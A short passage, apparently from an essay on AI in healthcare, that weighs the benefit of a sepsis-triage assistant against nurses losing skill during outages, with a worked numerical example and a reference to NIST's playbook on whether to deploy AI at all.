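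The most drastic response is not to automate the function. NIST's playbook includes a decision about whether to deploy an AI system at all, since AI may not be the right solution. Running the paired test before the hospital adopts an assistant would help with this decision, because keeping an existing process is much easier than rebuilding one after staff have moved on to other work.

But refusing to automate can do more harm than the gap itself. Suppose nurses working alone recognise 80% of sepsis patients, and the assistant raises this to 95%. Over the 356 days a year when the assistant works, about 770 more patients get the right rating. Even if the nurses' rate without it falls to 60% because they have lost practice, about 26 fewer patients get the right rating over the other nine days than if the nurses had always worked alone. The gap is still worth closing, but it would be a poor reason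 to reject the assistant. Refusal makes more sense if the AI adds little on a normal day, or if even a short loss could do more harm than years of better service would prevent.
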